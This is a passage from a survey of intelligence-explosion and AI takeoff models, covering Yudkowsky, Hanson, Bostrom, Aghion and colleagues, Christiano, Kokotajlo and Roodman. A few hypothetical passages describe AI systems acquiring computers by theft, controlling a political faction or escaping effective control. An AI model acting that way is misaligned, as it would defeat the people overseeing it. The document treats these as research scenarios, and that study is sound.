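Sandberg warned that it is easy to cherry-pick past turning points, even unconsciously. We also know more about recent history, and recent changes may seem more dramatic because they are close to us. People who already believe in a particular kind of singularity are also more likely to try fitting curves that contain one. Modis and Kurzweil drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same dataset, which suggests these problems are serious. Sandberg thought that even perfect data on past turning points probably couldn't confirm or refute an intelligence explosion, because an explosion need not continue any earlier trend.

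### The missing model of intelligence

Sandberg also found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He thought this might be both the most important problem in the field and the hardest, since solving it seemed to require understanding superhuman minds, or at least finding limits on their abilities and growth.

Neither Solomonoff's model nor Moravec's has a variable for how intelligent a machine is, though both seem to describe Good's loop. Solomonoff's C counts researchers of roughly human ability, and Moravec's V measures how fast computers run.

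In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explicitly distinguished the process that Solomonoff described, which he called a "speed explosion", from an intelligence explosion, and argued that either could happen without the other. Good's argument requires what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

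Suppose each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. But if the gains halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. The thesis also does not specify how long each generation takes. Chalmers fits infinitely many generations into four years only by assuming that each machine is also twice as fast as its designer, so that the design times are two years, one year, six months and so on.

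Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but still found the thesis plausible. He argued that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing built on centuries of mathematics, and one brilliant designer's success is little guide to how hard the next improvement would be for a machine that had already made the easy ones.

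The argument also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers noted that if a process explodes on one scale, there is almost certainly another scale, perhaps logarithmic, on which it doesn't. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, gives an example of the reverse using chess, where perfect play sets an upper limit on skill. If that limit is 1, and a program's skill I rises steadily until it reaches the limit at time 1, there is no explosion. But if we measure skill as 1/(1 − I) instead, it becomes infinite at time 1. Hutter thought the original scale more sensible, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer it. Economists can at least measure output in dollars, but the shape of an intelligence curve means little without a defensible unit.

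Hutter also questioned whether more computing power would produce more intelligence. If it sped up a simulated society and its surroundings equally, the inhabitants would notice no change. If it was used to add more inhabitants, each would be no smarter, though the society as a whole might be. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) repeats a simpler example from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however much you speed up its thinking.

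Chalmers proposed replacing a general measure of intelligence with a measure of any ability that helps a machine build machines with more of that ability, such as programming. Such an ability is easier to measure, but modelers would still have to estimate how much each gain in it contributes to the next. Yudkowsky made returns of this kind the subject of his 2013 research agenda.

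## Yudkowsky's 2013 agenda: returns on cognitive reinvestment

The agenda grew out of a disagreement with Hanson, which the two argued in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Both expected machines to speed up growth enormously, but Yudkowsky thought a single system could improve itself until it was far ahead of all others. Hanson expected many systems to improve together by trading and copying, so that none got far ahead.

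Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools, keeps them secret, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that improve one another. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

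Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, which was improving the inventor's own intelligence. Science and technology build on themselves, but the human brain that does the work stays the same. Inventing a better computer mouse, for example, doesn't improve the inventor's brain. An AI that can rewrite its own code could also improve its own ability to invent.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had no theoretical argument for ranking changes to the inventor so far above other innovations. He also inferred from the ranking that, among human innovations, the arrival of culture should have sped up growth the most, and later changes such as writing and science much less. His estimated speed-ups for hunting, farming and industry are all of similar size, which doesn't fit that pattern. This is a weak test, though, because the figure for hunting compares economic output with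 the size of animal brains.

### Fermi's reactor and three values of k

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) tries to turn this argument into a research problem. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much thinking ability a mind gains by using its thinking to make itself larger, faster or better designed. Yudkowsky introduces it by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

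In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. If k is below one, a steady supply of neutrons from outside raises the total until it levels off at 1/(1 − k) times that supply, which is ten times at k = 0.9 and a hundred times at k = 0.99. If k is above one, the reaction grows by itself. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

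The reaction's speed also depends on how long each generation of neutrons takes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from decaying fission products. Without them k was 0.9946, so the reaction needed the late neutrons to grow, and their delay slowed it. If k had been 1.0006 from the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew the difference because he understood the physics of fission, and he couldn't have learned it by extending the graph of neutron readings.

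The same is true of investment. A return of 0.1% an hour, reinvested every hour, multiplies the original sum by about 6,300 in a year, far more than an investment that pays back a hundredfold once a year.

This k differs from the exponent B in the growth equation. A constant k above one, with generations of constant length, produces exponential growth, which corresponds to B = 0. Growth becomes hyperbolic only if k rises or the generations shorten as the mind improves. Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor, without units, to distinguish three positions.

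He calls the view that k is below one the "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in performance. If self-improvement follows the same pattern, an AI that spends w units of work on improving itself would gain only log(w). If it added that gain to its effort, its next gain would be log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three gains are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.

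That sequence levels off partly because it counts only one period of the AI's work. Suppose instead that intelligence is the logarithm of all the work the AI has ever done, and that each month it does as many units of work as its current intelligence. The AI then never stops improving, but it takes about 78,000 months to double its intelligence from 6.9. With either way of counting work, people wouldn't gain much by building such an AI.

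A k slightly above one produces an "intelligence combustion". The world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, moving from brains to chips makes no fundamental difference, and any single AI contributes little compared with seven billion people. Growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

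Yudkowsky defended a k far above one, with fast reinvestment. He argued that people developed agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do both by rewriting its code or by renting or stealing computers. It wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories, the equivalent of the late neutrons.

### Why he didn't extend past trends

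Yudkowsky listed many historical trends, including chip speeds, world output and scientific papers, which suggest different returns. He thought it was a mistake to pick one and extend it to AI, and drew on the economist Robert Lucas's argument that predicting the effect of a new policy requires a model of the behaviour behind the old trend. Economists had observed a trade-off between unemployment and inflation while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When it accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the trade-off shifted.

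Yudkowsky considered Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, a trend of this kind. He once asked Kurzweil why his chart continued it unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer matched a billion human brains. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought they should speed it up. If human engineers double computer speeds every 18 months, engineers who run on those computers should finish each doubling in half the time of the last, and speeds would reach infinity after 36 months, much as in Moravec's equations. Yudkowsky believed that progress would speed up, though he didn't believe the 36-month figure.

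He went further and claimed that any regular difficulty curve that prevents an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers made slower than exponential progress. That is true only if the number of engineers is constant. As Bloom's estimate illustrates, a growing research workforce can keep progress steady on a difficulty curve that would make a self-improving AI slow down.

Yudkowsky had a better argument in the case of Intel. Its research investment grew exponentially, but its chips improved even faster. In the idea production function, the ratio of technology's steady growth rate to the growth rate of research effort is λ/(1 − φ). For φ below 1, this ratio exceeds 1 exactly when B = λ + φ − 1 is positive. His observation therefore points towards acceleration, and later estimates of r are based on similar comparisons. But he gave no figures for the two growth rates, and the calculation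 leaves out the time it takes to build factories.

Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view, predicting an event from similar past events rather than from its details. For example, people estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by remembering when they finished last year than by imagining this year's trips. Yudkowsky replied that this works when the new case closely resembles the old ones. People compared AI to different things. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one sceptic chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which had never come true.

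Hanson answered that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, so people should first show that an abstraction works on familiar problems. This objection applies to Yudkowsky's difficulty curves, which nobody can observe directly. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. But he thought people could at least check a causal model's assumptions, whereas two people who chose different comparisons had nothing further to discuss.

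### Evidence from brains and evolution

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but most of the difference probably lies in how the brain works, so Yudkowsky didn't conclude that quadrupling a chimpanzee's brain would produce a human. He reasoned instead from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Natural selection should shift energy between organs until an extra unit would help reproduction equally in any organ.

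Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the energy. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink, freeing energy for other uses such as the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew. Better brain designs must therefore have made extra brain tissue more valuable, just as people may spend more on lighting when it becomes more efficient.

This is good evidence against a fizzle in which every step up in intelligence needs ten times the hardware. It doesn't provide a return curve, because evolution selects for reproduction rather than intelligence. It also doesn't show how much of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from better individual brains. If people pulled ahead mainly because language let them accumulate knowledge, an AI couldn't repeat that gain. Yudkowsky accepted that such one-time thresholds exist, but doubted that a species as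 young as ours had already crossed them all.

He also looked at the pace of human evolution. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to us. If each improvement had been ten times harder than the last, the second interval should have been much longer. One objection is that natural selection for intelligence may have strengthened as our ancestors competed increasingly with their brains, which could have hidden the growing difficulty.

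Yudkowsky answered this with population genetics. If a mutation raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s, and spreading takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With s = 3% and N = 100,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 768 generations. With s = 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 7,700 generations. So if each improvement had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, brain evolution would have almost stopped. The main exception would be if slightly cleverer people had many more children for some other reason, such as everyone wanting the cleverest mate.

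Yudkowsky "folds in" the evolutionary curve to apply it to AI. Evolution improved brains from outside with roughly constant optimization pressure, while a self-improving AI supplies its own pressure, and more of it as it gets smarter. If constant pressure produces linear gains, then pressure proportional to intelligence produces exponential growth, which is again the case B = 0. Faster growth requires gains that get easier. The apparent acceleration in brain growth could be evidence of this, but Yudkowsky admitted that stronger selection might explain it instead. Whether gains are "linear" also depends on how we measure intelligence, as Hutter's chess example illustrates.

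The argument also assumes that what was easy for evolution will be easy for engineers. Yudkowsky's reason was that engineers can plan ahead, so they can design things like freely rotating wheels, which evolution almost never produces. He recognised that engineers could find every step easier and still face a curve of a different shape. For example, they might take 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*, though he would be "astonished" if they did.

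Yudkowsky's evidence on speed is more mixed. Discoveries often have to come in sequence, so Intel can't produce new chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers. Neurons fire about 100 times a second, while a 2013 processor could perform about a billion sequential steps in the same time. He therefore expected better-designed minds to help most, faster minds next, and extra minds, the only kind Hanson's model counted, least.

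Yudkowsky also cited Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess victory over an online team of more than 50,000 people as evidence that many minds combine badly. He later added that Kasparov had apparently read the team's discussions during the game, which substantially weakened the evidence.

Faster thinkers may still have to wait for experiments, as physicists wait for particle accelerators and astronomers for telescopes. Yudkowsky replied that most laboratories close overnight, so their researchers' time must be scarcer than their equipment. That is true of laboratories today, but it may not be true for researchers who think a million times faster. He expected a superintelligence to shorten the wait by predicting protein structures, ordering custom proteins online and using them to build molecular machines. AlphaFold, a narrow AI system from DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting single protein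 structures in 2020, and no such machines have followed. A general superintelligence might do more with the same predictions, but prediction was evidently not the only obstacle.

### Three steps towards a formal model

Yudkowsky didn't combine this evidence into a model. He proposed that other researchers do so in three steps:

1. Write down each position separately as a set of curves that relate total investment to output. State which historical observations rule out which curves, and how smooth the curves have to be.
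2. Build a common model from which researchers can assemble every position, with a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes.
3. Choose a range of curves wide enough to include something like the truth, give simpler curves more weight, update those weights on the historical evidence, and calculate the probability of each outcome.

The first two steps would only make disagreements explicit. Yudkowsky expected even the third to yield only a few yes-or-no answers rather than precise growth rates. He thought completing all three might take a PhD thesis or a funded team.

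He also sorted questions by whether an answer would change what people do and whether anyone could realistically find it. Three seemed promising:

- Could an AI less intelligent than people start an explosion because it can modify itself more easily?
- How fast would AI be improving itself when it reached roughly human level?
- Would early growth be smooth or jerky?

Yudkowsky already had opinions on three more questions: whether human intelligence is close to the limit, whether Good's argument for an intelligence explosion works, and whether such an explosion would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. He thought a formal argument might persuade outsiders or expose a mistake.

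Yudkowsky was pessimistic about predicting when an explosion would happen, identifying the best warning sign, and comparing the value of smarter researchers with that of a thousand times as much computing power. On timing, Moravec had estimated that matching the brain would take 100 trillion operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed by 2008, earlier than Moravec predicted, but did not become intelligent. Yudkowsky's median date for AI differed from his colleague Carl Shulman's by 45 years.

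### Grace's study of algorithms

The agenda's first substantial product was *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), which collected data on how quickly existing algorithms had improved. Katja Grace was a visiting researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. In its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, MIRI wrote that the purpose was to shed light on "intelligence explosion microeconomics".

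| Domain | What Grace found |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | Performance rose 5–15% a year in competitions |
| Chess and Go | Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one handicap stone a year over three. Hardware explains roughly half of each |
| Physics simulations | Hardware explains roughly half of the improvement |
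| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades, with an unclear contribution from hardware |
| Mixed integer programming (optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers) | Some algorithms roughly doubled in speed each year |
| Machine learning | Gains in percentage accuracy diminished steeply, though some vision tasks had recently improved faster |

Overall, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, and progress was fairly smooth from year to year. These results give little support to the idea that one sudden insight would put a project far ahead. They also weaken Yudkowsky's claim that modern chess programs on ten-year-old computers clearly beat old programs on modern computers. If hardware explains about half of the progress in chess, the two should play about equally well, although Grace describes the chess estimates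 as very noisy.

Her fastest results may be unrepresentative, because people tend to report on algorithms that have improved a lot. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to avoid a narrow sample. Her machine learning result was also soon out of date. The research group AI Impacts noted in 2017 that the field had since progressed faster.

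A bigger problem for the agenda is that the study measures rates rather than returns. Grace suggested that if algorithms reliably doubled in performance every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. But to know whether AI researchers would speed up this process, we need to know how much work went into each doubling, and she found research effort much harder to measure than results. Some of the algorithmic progress may also have depended on better hardware, since some improvements only help on fast computers. Software that improved itself on a fixed set of machines would not benefit from better hardware.

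Researchers also tried to write down the return curves. In 2014, Bostrom published a simple equation for the rate of improvement. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* treats intelligence as an input that belongs to one project.

### Would one project pull ahead?

Hanson's objections to a local takeoff don't depend on low returns. During the debate he said the winner of a competition gains a smaller lead if information leaks, if competitors share technical standards, and if they buy inputs from each other. He thought farming and industry had produced less unequal outcomes than the origin of life mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

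Yudkowsky accepted that copying matters. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. But chimpanzees couldn't copy our ancestors' genes, so they fell further behind. He thought AI projects would be more like separate species, because their designs were incompatible and the leading ones might keep their research secret. If returns were high enough, even a seven-day lead could become decisive. Still, open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing ideas, which helped persuade him that Hanson's scenario was "not completely unthinkable".

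Hanson also objected to how Yudkowsky read his growth model. He said that leaving out faster and better-designed minds didn't mean he thought their effects were negligible, because every model has to leave out important things. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that these omissions all made the growth estimate too low.

Other readers questioned the comparison with a chain reaction. One objected that if investments multiplied like neutrons, whoever earned the highest return should already own the Earth. One answer is that humans, as a species, more or less own it. Among people, competitors can copy a successful investor, which is again Hanson's point about leaks.

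Another reader saw no reason for returns to follow one smooth curve from far below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky's report anticipates this objection. He agreed that the curve must be irregular somewhere, but thought it would be a strange coincidence if further progress became much harder just as AI reached human level. This is a reasonable argument against a barrier at exactly human level, but a barrier somewhat above it could still end an explosion early.

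Hanson's models estimate how fast the economy grows once machines can replace workers. Yudkowsky asked how much each improvement in a mind adds to its ability to make the next one, a question that a modeller could study without representing an economy. He didn't estimate that return himself or fit a curve to any of his evidence. His report's one growth equation describes computers designed by researchers who run on them, and he didn't believe its result was quantitatively accurate.

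## Automation, bottlenecks and definitions of takeoff, 2014–2018

Yudkowsky left his question about returns without a general equation. Bostrom supplied one in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

dI/dt = O/R

I is the intelligence of an AI system. O, which Bostrom called optimization power, is the effort that goes into improving the system. R, which he called recalcitrance, is the effort that each unit of improvement takes. O should rise as an AI approaches human level, because the project attracts money and people, and should rise further once the AI helps to improve itself. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement.

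For a worked example, let a human team supply one unit of effort and the AI supply I units, so that crossover comes at I = 1. The equation becomes

dI/dt = 0.46·(1 + I)/R

with time in years. The constant 0.46 makes the total effort, 1 + I, double every 18 months if R stays at 1. The table starts at crossover and compares three assumptions about R, all of which give the same initial pace.

| Recalcitrance | I after 1 year | After 18 months | After 15 years |
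|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with intelligence (R = I) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| Constant (R = 1) | 2.2 | 3 | 2,047 |
| Falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I) | 3.8 | infinite | – |

Constant recalcitrance (R) leads to exponential growth. If R = 1/I, the equation is the same as the one Moravec considered most realistic, and I becomes infinite 18 months after crossover.

With R = I, growth is linear. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) used a similar case to argue that rising recalcitrance would prevent an explosion, and claimed that Bostrom never mentioned this possibility. But according to *Superintelligence 6*, notes for an online reading group, Bostrom expected diminishing returns from several routes to greater intelligence, including drugs and, eventually, brain emulation.

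### Effort and resistance without units

As Benthall noted, Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities. A system could improve quickly because people are working hard on it or because it is easy to improve, and the equation can't separate the two. Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance was Moore's law. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that the resources going into chips were also growing, so the trend may only show that chipmakers were trying harder.

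Effort is difficult to measure even in ordinary industries. *Superintelligence 6* finds surprisingly little relationship between funding for renewable energy since the 1970s and technical progress, though public budgets may be a poor measure of total effort. It also uses Google to illustrate how far a project can be from crossover. If Google made searching 10% faster and its employees spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, they would save only 0.05% of that time.

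Bostrom concluded that a takeoff lasting minutes to years was likely. According to the reading-group notes, however, some of his reasons describe gains that developers would probably use up before AI reached human level. For example, he suggested that a human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the whole internet. Developers have since trained language models on much of the internet from the start.

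Benthall tried to make recalcitrance more concrete by considering one ability, prediction. An AI that predicts by updating its beliefs on data can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better beliefs or gathering better data. But it can't improve calculations that are already exact, its hardware limits its speed, and it can't intelligently change its starting beliefs without data. He concluded that an AI can't easily improve its predictions by self-modification alone. This is a weak argument against an intelligence explosion, because he didn't estimate how far an AI would be from these limits when it started improving itself, and because an AI could also buy hardware and collect data.

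Hoffman's model includes such purchases. He lets intelligence depend on software S and hardware H:

I = S^α·H^β

The AI divides its effort between improving its software and earning money for hardware. If hardware prices stay fixed, its intelligence grows exponentially when α + β = 1, reaches infinity when the sum is higher, and grows more slowly than exponentially when it is lower. The best share of effort to put into software is α/(α + β), which is one third when α = 0.3 and β = 0.6.

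This share affects whether one project would pull ahead. A project can keep its software secret, but it has to buy hardware from the wider economy, as its competitors do. Hoffman didn't estimate the exponents, but researchers can test software and hardware separately, which they can't do with optimization power and recalcitrance. Later takeoff models also separate software from hardware.

### A ceiling on output when machines do 90% of tasks

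Hoffman's formula and Hanson's continuum of jobs both have an elasticity of substitution of one. In 2017, Aghion and colleagues examined the effects of a lower elasticity.

They started from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which the capital exponent α in a Cobb-Douglas production function is the share of tasks that machines do. If technology improves at rate g, output per person grows at g/(1 − α). With g at 1% a year, automation that raises α from a third to a half raises growth from 1.5% to 2%. If the model were right, two centuries of automation should have steadily raised both growth and the share of income going to capital, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

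Aghion and colleagues therefore made tasks hard to substitute for one another. Let m be the share of tasks that machines do, and spread machines K evenly over those tasks and workers L evenly over the rest. With an elasticity of 0.5 and technology held constant, their production function simplifies to

1/Y = m²/K + (1 − m)²/L

With one unit of labour and no automation, output is 1. If machines do 90% of tasks, output rises to 11 with 10 units of machines, 55 with 100 units and 93 with 1,000 units. Even with unlimited machines, it never exceeds 100. Workers then do ten times as much of each remaining task, and the automated tasks no longer limit output, but the remaining 10% still do.

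A ceiling doesn't have to be low, however. In general, its height is

(1/(1 − m))^(1/(1 − ε))

where ε is the elasticity. With m = 0.9, the ceiling is about 22 times the original output if ε is 0.25, 100 times if it is 0.5, and 100,000 times if it is 0.8. At 3% growth, even a hundredfold increase would take about 155 years. So the existence of bottlenecks doesn't rule out a period of very fast growth, and small disagreements about the elasticity can matter enormously.

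The result is a version of the cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for instance, became much more productive and now accounts for a small part of output. In the example, workers receive 11% of income when there are 10 units of machines and 93% when there are 1,000, because the machines' products have become so cheap. Aghion and colleagues write that growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

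This also explains how automation could continue for centuries without speeding up growth. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling in the example rises by 2% a year, and output eventually grows at the same rate. In one simulation, workers still receive about two thirds of income as the share of automated tasks approaches 100%. But growth and income shares would generally not both stay steady if machines also got better at the tasks they already do. Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's GATE also use gradual automation of tasks.

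### When automation reaches research

Aghion and colleagues then applied the same reasoning to the idea production function. If machines do a fixed share of research tasks and the elasticity is below one, human researchers remain the bottleneck. If φ is also below one, this automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Continuing automation can sustain growth with a constant number of researchers, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

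For a singularity, the elasticity decides how complete automation has to be. If it is below one, machines must do every research task. If it is exactly one, partial automation can be enough. Let α be the automated share of tasks in producing goods and β the automated share in research. When technology raises output one for one, the condition for infinite output at a finite date is

β / ((1 − α)(1 − φ)) > 1

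If people make all the goods (α = 0) and machines do all the research (β = 1), the condition reduces to φ > 0. If α, β and φ are all one half, the left side is 2 and growth explodes, even though people still do half of all tasks. The economist Philip Trammell later found a mistake in the published proof of this condition and supplied a correct one.

Under this condition, the weight to put on evidence that ideas are getting harder to find also depends on how many goods tasks are automated. If φ = −2.1, which corresponds to Bloom's estimate, and a third of goods tasks are automated, no amount of research automation produces a singularity. If 80% of goods tasks are automated, automating 62% of research is just enough. The threshold falls because machines also produce the output that is invested in more research machines.

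Growth might not explode even after full automation. An AI could avoid the long training that human scientists need as knowledge accumulates, but Aghion and colleagues wrote that if the easy discoveries have already been made, AI "would not change what is in the pond." Physical limits could also restrain growth. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics leaves little room for power plants to improve, and economic growth has not accelerated. This is a good reason to doubt that output would become infinite, but weaker evidence against a large temporary acceleration, since those computers couldn't do most of the tasks that people did.

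### Christiano's two doublings

Bostrom called a takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. To apply his categories, people first had to agree on when an AI had reached human level.

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff based only on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one year.

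Suppose annual growth is 3% one year and then 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96% and 192%. Output more than doubles over the four years in which growth rises from 6% to 48%, before any one-year doubling begins, so this takeoff is slow. If growth instead stays at 3% for several years and then jumps to 12%, 48% and 192%, output rises by only 76% in the four years before the 192% year, so the takeoff is fast. Even in the slow takeoff, annual growth rises within six years from 3% to 192%, at which output nearly triples in a year.

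People had previously argued over whether an AI project would suddenly overtake the rest of the world while the economy still looked normal, or whether weaker AI systems would transform the economy first. Under Christiano's definition, these scenarios implied different paths for the same series of numbers. He expected the second because he thought developers would build and use slightly worse systems before the most powerful ones, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one third.

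Daniel Kokotajlo applied the definition to the past in an analysis for AI Impacts, looking for periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found only two apparent cases, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BCE and one between 4,000 and 3,000 BCE, and both rest on very sparse data. The industrial revolution was therefore a slow takeoff by this standard.

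Slow takeoff in this sense is compatible with hyperbolic growth. In the growth equation, each doubling takes 2^B times as long as the next, so every smooth curve with B below 2 counts as slow, including those that reach infinity in finite time. With Roodman's B of 0.55, each doubling takes only 1.46 times as long as the next. The definition is therefore more useful for identifying sudden breaks in growth than for measuring its speed.

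Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that world output is the wrong thing to measure. He cared most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and argued that it could come before growth speeds up. For instance, automating much of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, but a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to control a political faction. He compared this to European colonialism. Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth only picked up strongly around 1850.

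He also described two scenarios in which the definition is misleading. In one, useful AI causes widespread alarm years before a dangerous system appears, but companies take so long to deploy it that growth later jumps from 3% to 300%. The definition counts this as fast even though people had plenty of warning. In the other, a government quickly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon escapes effective control, but the definition counts this as slow because the AI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

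The cost disease also means that a very large increase in what AI can produce might barely appear in the series. In the example with 90% of tasks automated, increasing machines from 1,000 to 10,000 units raises output by only 7%.

Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because companies could develop and release AI products much faster than earlier technologies. Kokotajlo preferred to define a slow takeoff by conditions such as whether smaller failures give people warning and whether many projects share the lead. He acknowledged that this definition lacked the precise criteria that Christiano's had provided.

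## Roodman's stochastic model of world output, 2020

Christiano defined slow and fast takeoff by the path of world output but did not estimate from history how likely each path was. David Roodman attempted such an estimate in 2020, using output figures that go back twelve thousand years. Like Hanson in his debate with Yudkowsky, he took the outside view, looking at how growth rates had changed in the past. He wanted to test a common expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up.

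### Two earlier fits to population

The curve that von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted to population in 1960 was close to the growth equation with B = 1. When B = 1, population multiplied by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity should be constant. With their date of 13 November 2026 and Roodman's population figures, the product is 231 billion in 1500, 216 billion in 1820, 198 billion in 1900 and 204 billion in 1960. This is a very good fit, given that population grew sevenfold over that period. The fit is worse for the year 1, when the product is about 340 billion.

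For the curve to hold as a forecast, population growth had to rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000 and 10% in 2016, but actual growth was already slowing by the 1970s.

The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a theoretical basis in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. Kremer assumed that technology's growth rate is proportional to population, because more people have more ideas. He also assumed that income per person stays near subsistence, as Malthus thought, so that better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. If land is fixed and output is A·P^α, where A is technology and P is population, constant income per person makes P proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Population's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of technology's, and so is also proportional to population, which gives the growth equation with B = 1.

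Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. He compared the growth rate between each pair of dates with the population at the first date. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 0.11.

### An economy in which every input responds to output

Kremer's assumption of constant income per person fails after about 1800. Roodman began with a model that doesn't need it:

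Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3

H is human capital, meaning skills and education. Natural resources are fixed and have the remaining exponent of 0.1. Each input gains from investment and loses a constant fraction of itself every year:

change in input per year = s·A^φ·Y − (loss rate × input)

| Input | Share of output invested (s) | Loss rate | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology (A) | 2.5% | 0.1% | −0.5 |
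| Capital (K) | 25% | 3% | 0 |
| Population (P) | 20% | 2% | −0.1 |
| Human capital (H) | 4% | 2% | 0.1 |

The exponent φ determines how technology changes the amount a unit of investment produces. It is negative for technology itself, so ideas get harder to find. Its small values for population and human capital represent parents having fewer but better-educated children as technology advances.

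This economy can't grow steadily. If output grew at a constant rate g, capital would have to grow at g too. Population would grow slightly slower and human capital slightly faster, and the two differences would cancel out. The production function would then give g = (technology's growth rate) + 0.9g, so output would have to grow ten times as fast as technology. But technology's growth rate is proportional to Y/A^1.5, so it is constant only if output grows 1.5 times as fast as technology. Both conditions can hold only if all the growth rates are zero.

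If a modeller makes technology exogenous, as Solow did, the second condition disappears. With technology growing at 0.3% a year, output settles at 3%.

The no-growth state is also unstable, and in this example it stays unstable for any φ above −9 in the technology equation. When Roodman recalculated Bloom's estimate with research measured by spending, he got a φ of −3. Growth can therefore explode even if ideas get harder to find quite steeply, because extra output also supports more people and capital. This depends on people continuing to turn extra output into population growth.

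Roodman simulated the economy twice, starting population at 1 each time. When the other three inputs started at 0.03117, the economy stayed nearly flat for centuries and then exploded around 1800. He had chosen the starting value to produce this date. When the inputs started at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, losses outran investment and the economy sank into a poverty trap. He found no way to tell which would happen, or when, without running the simulation.

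### Adding chance to the growth equation

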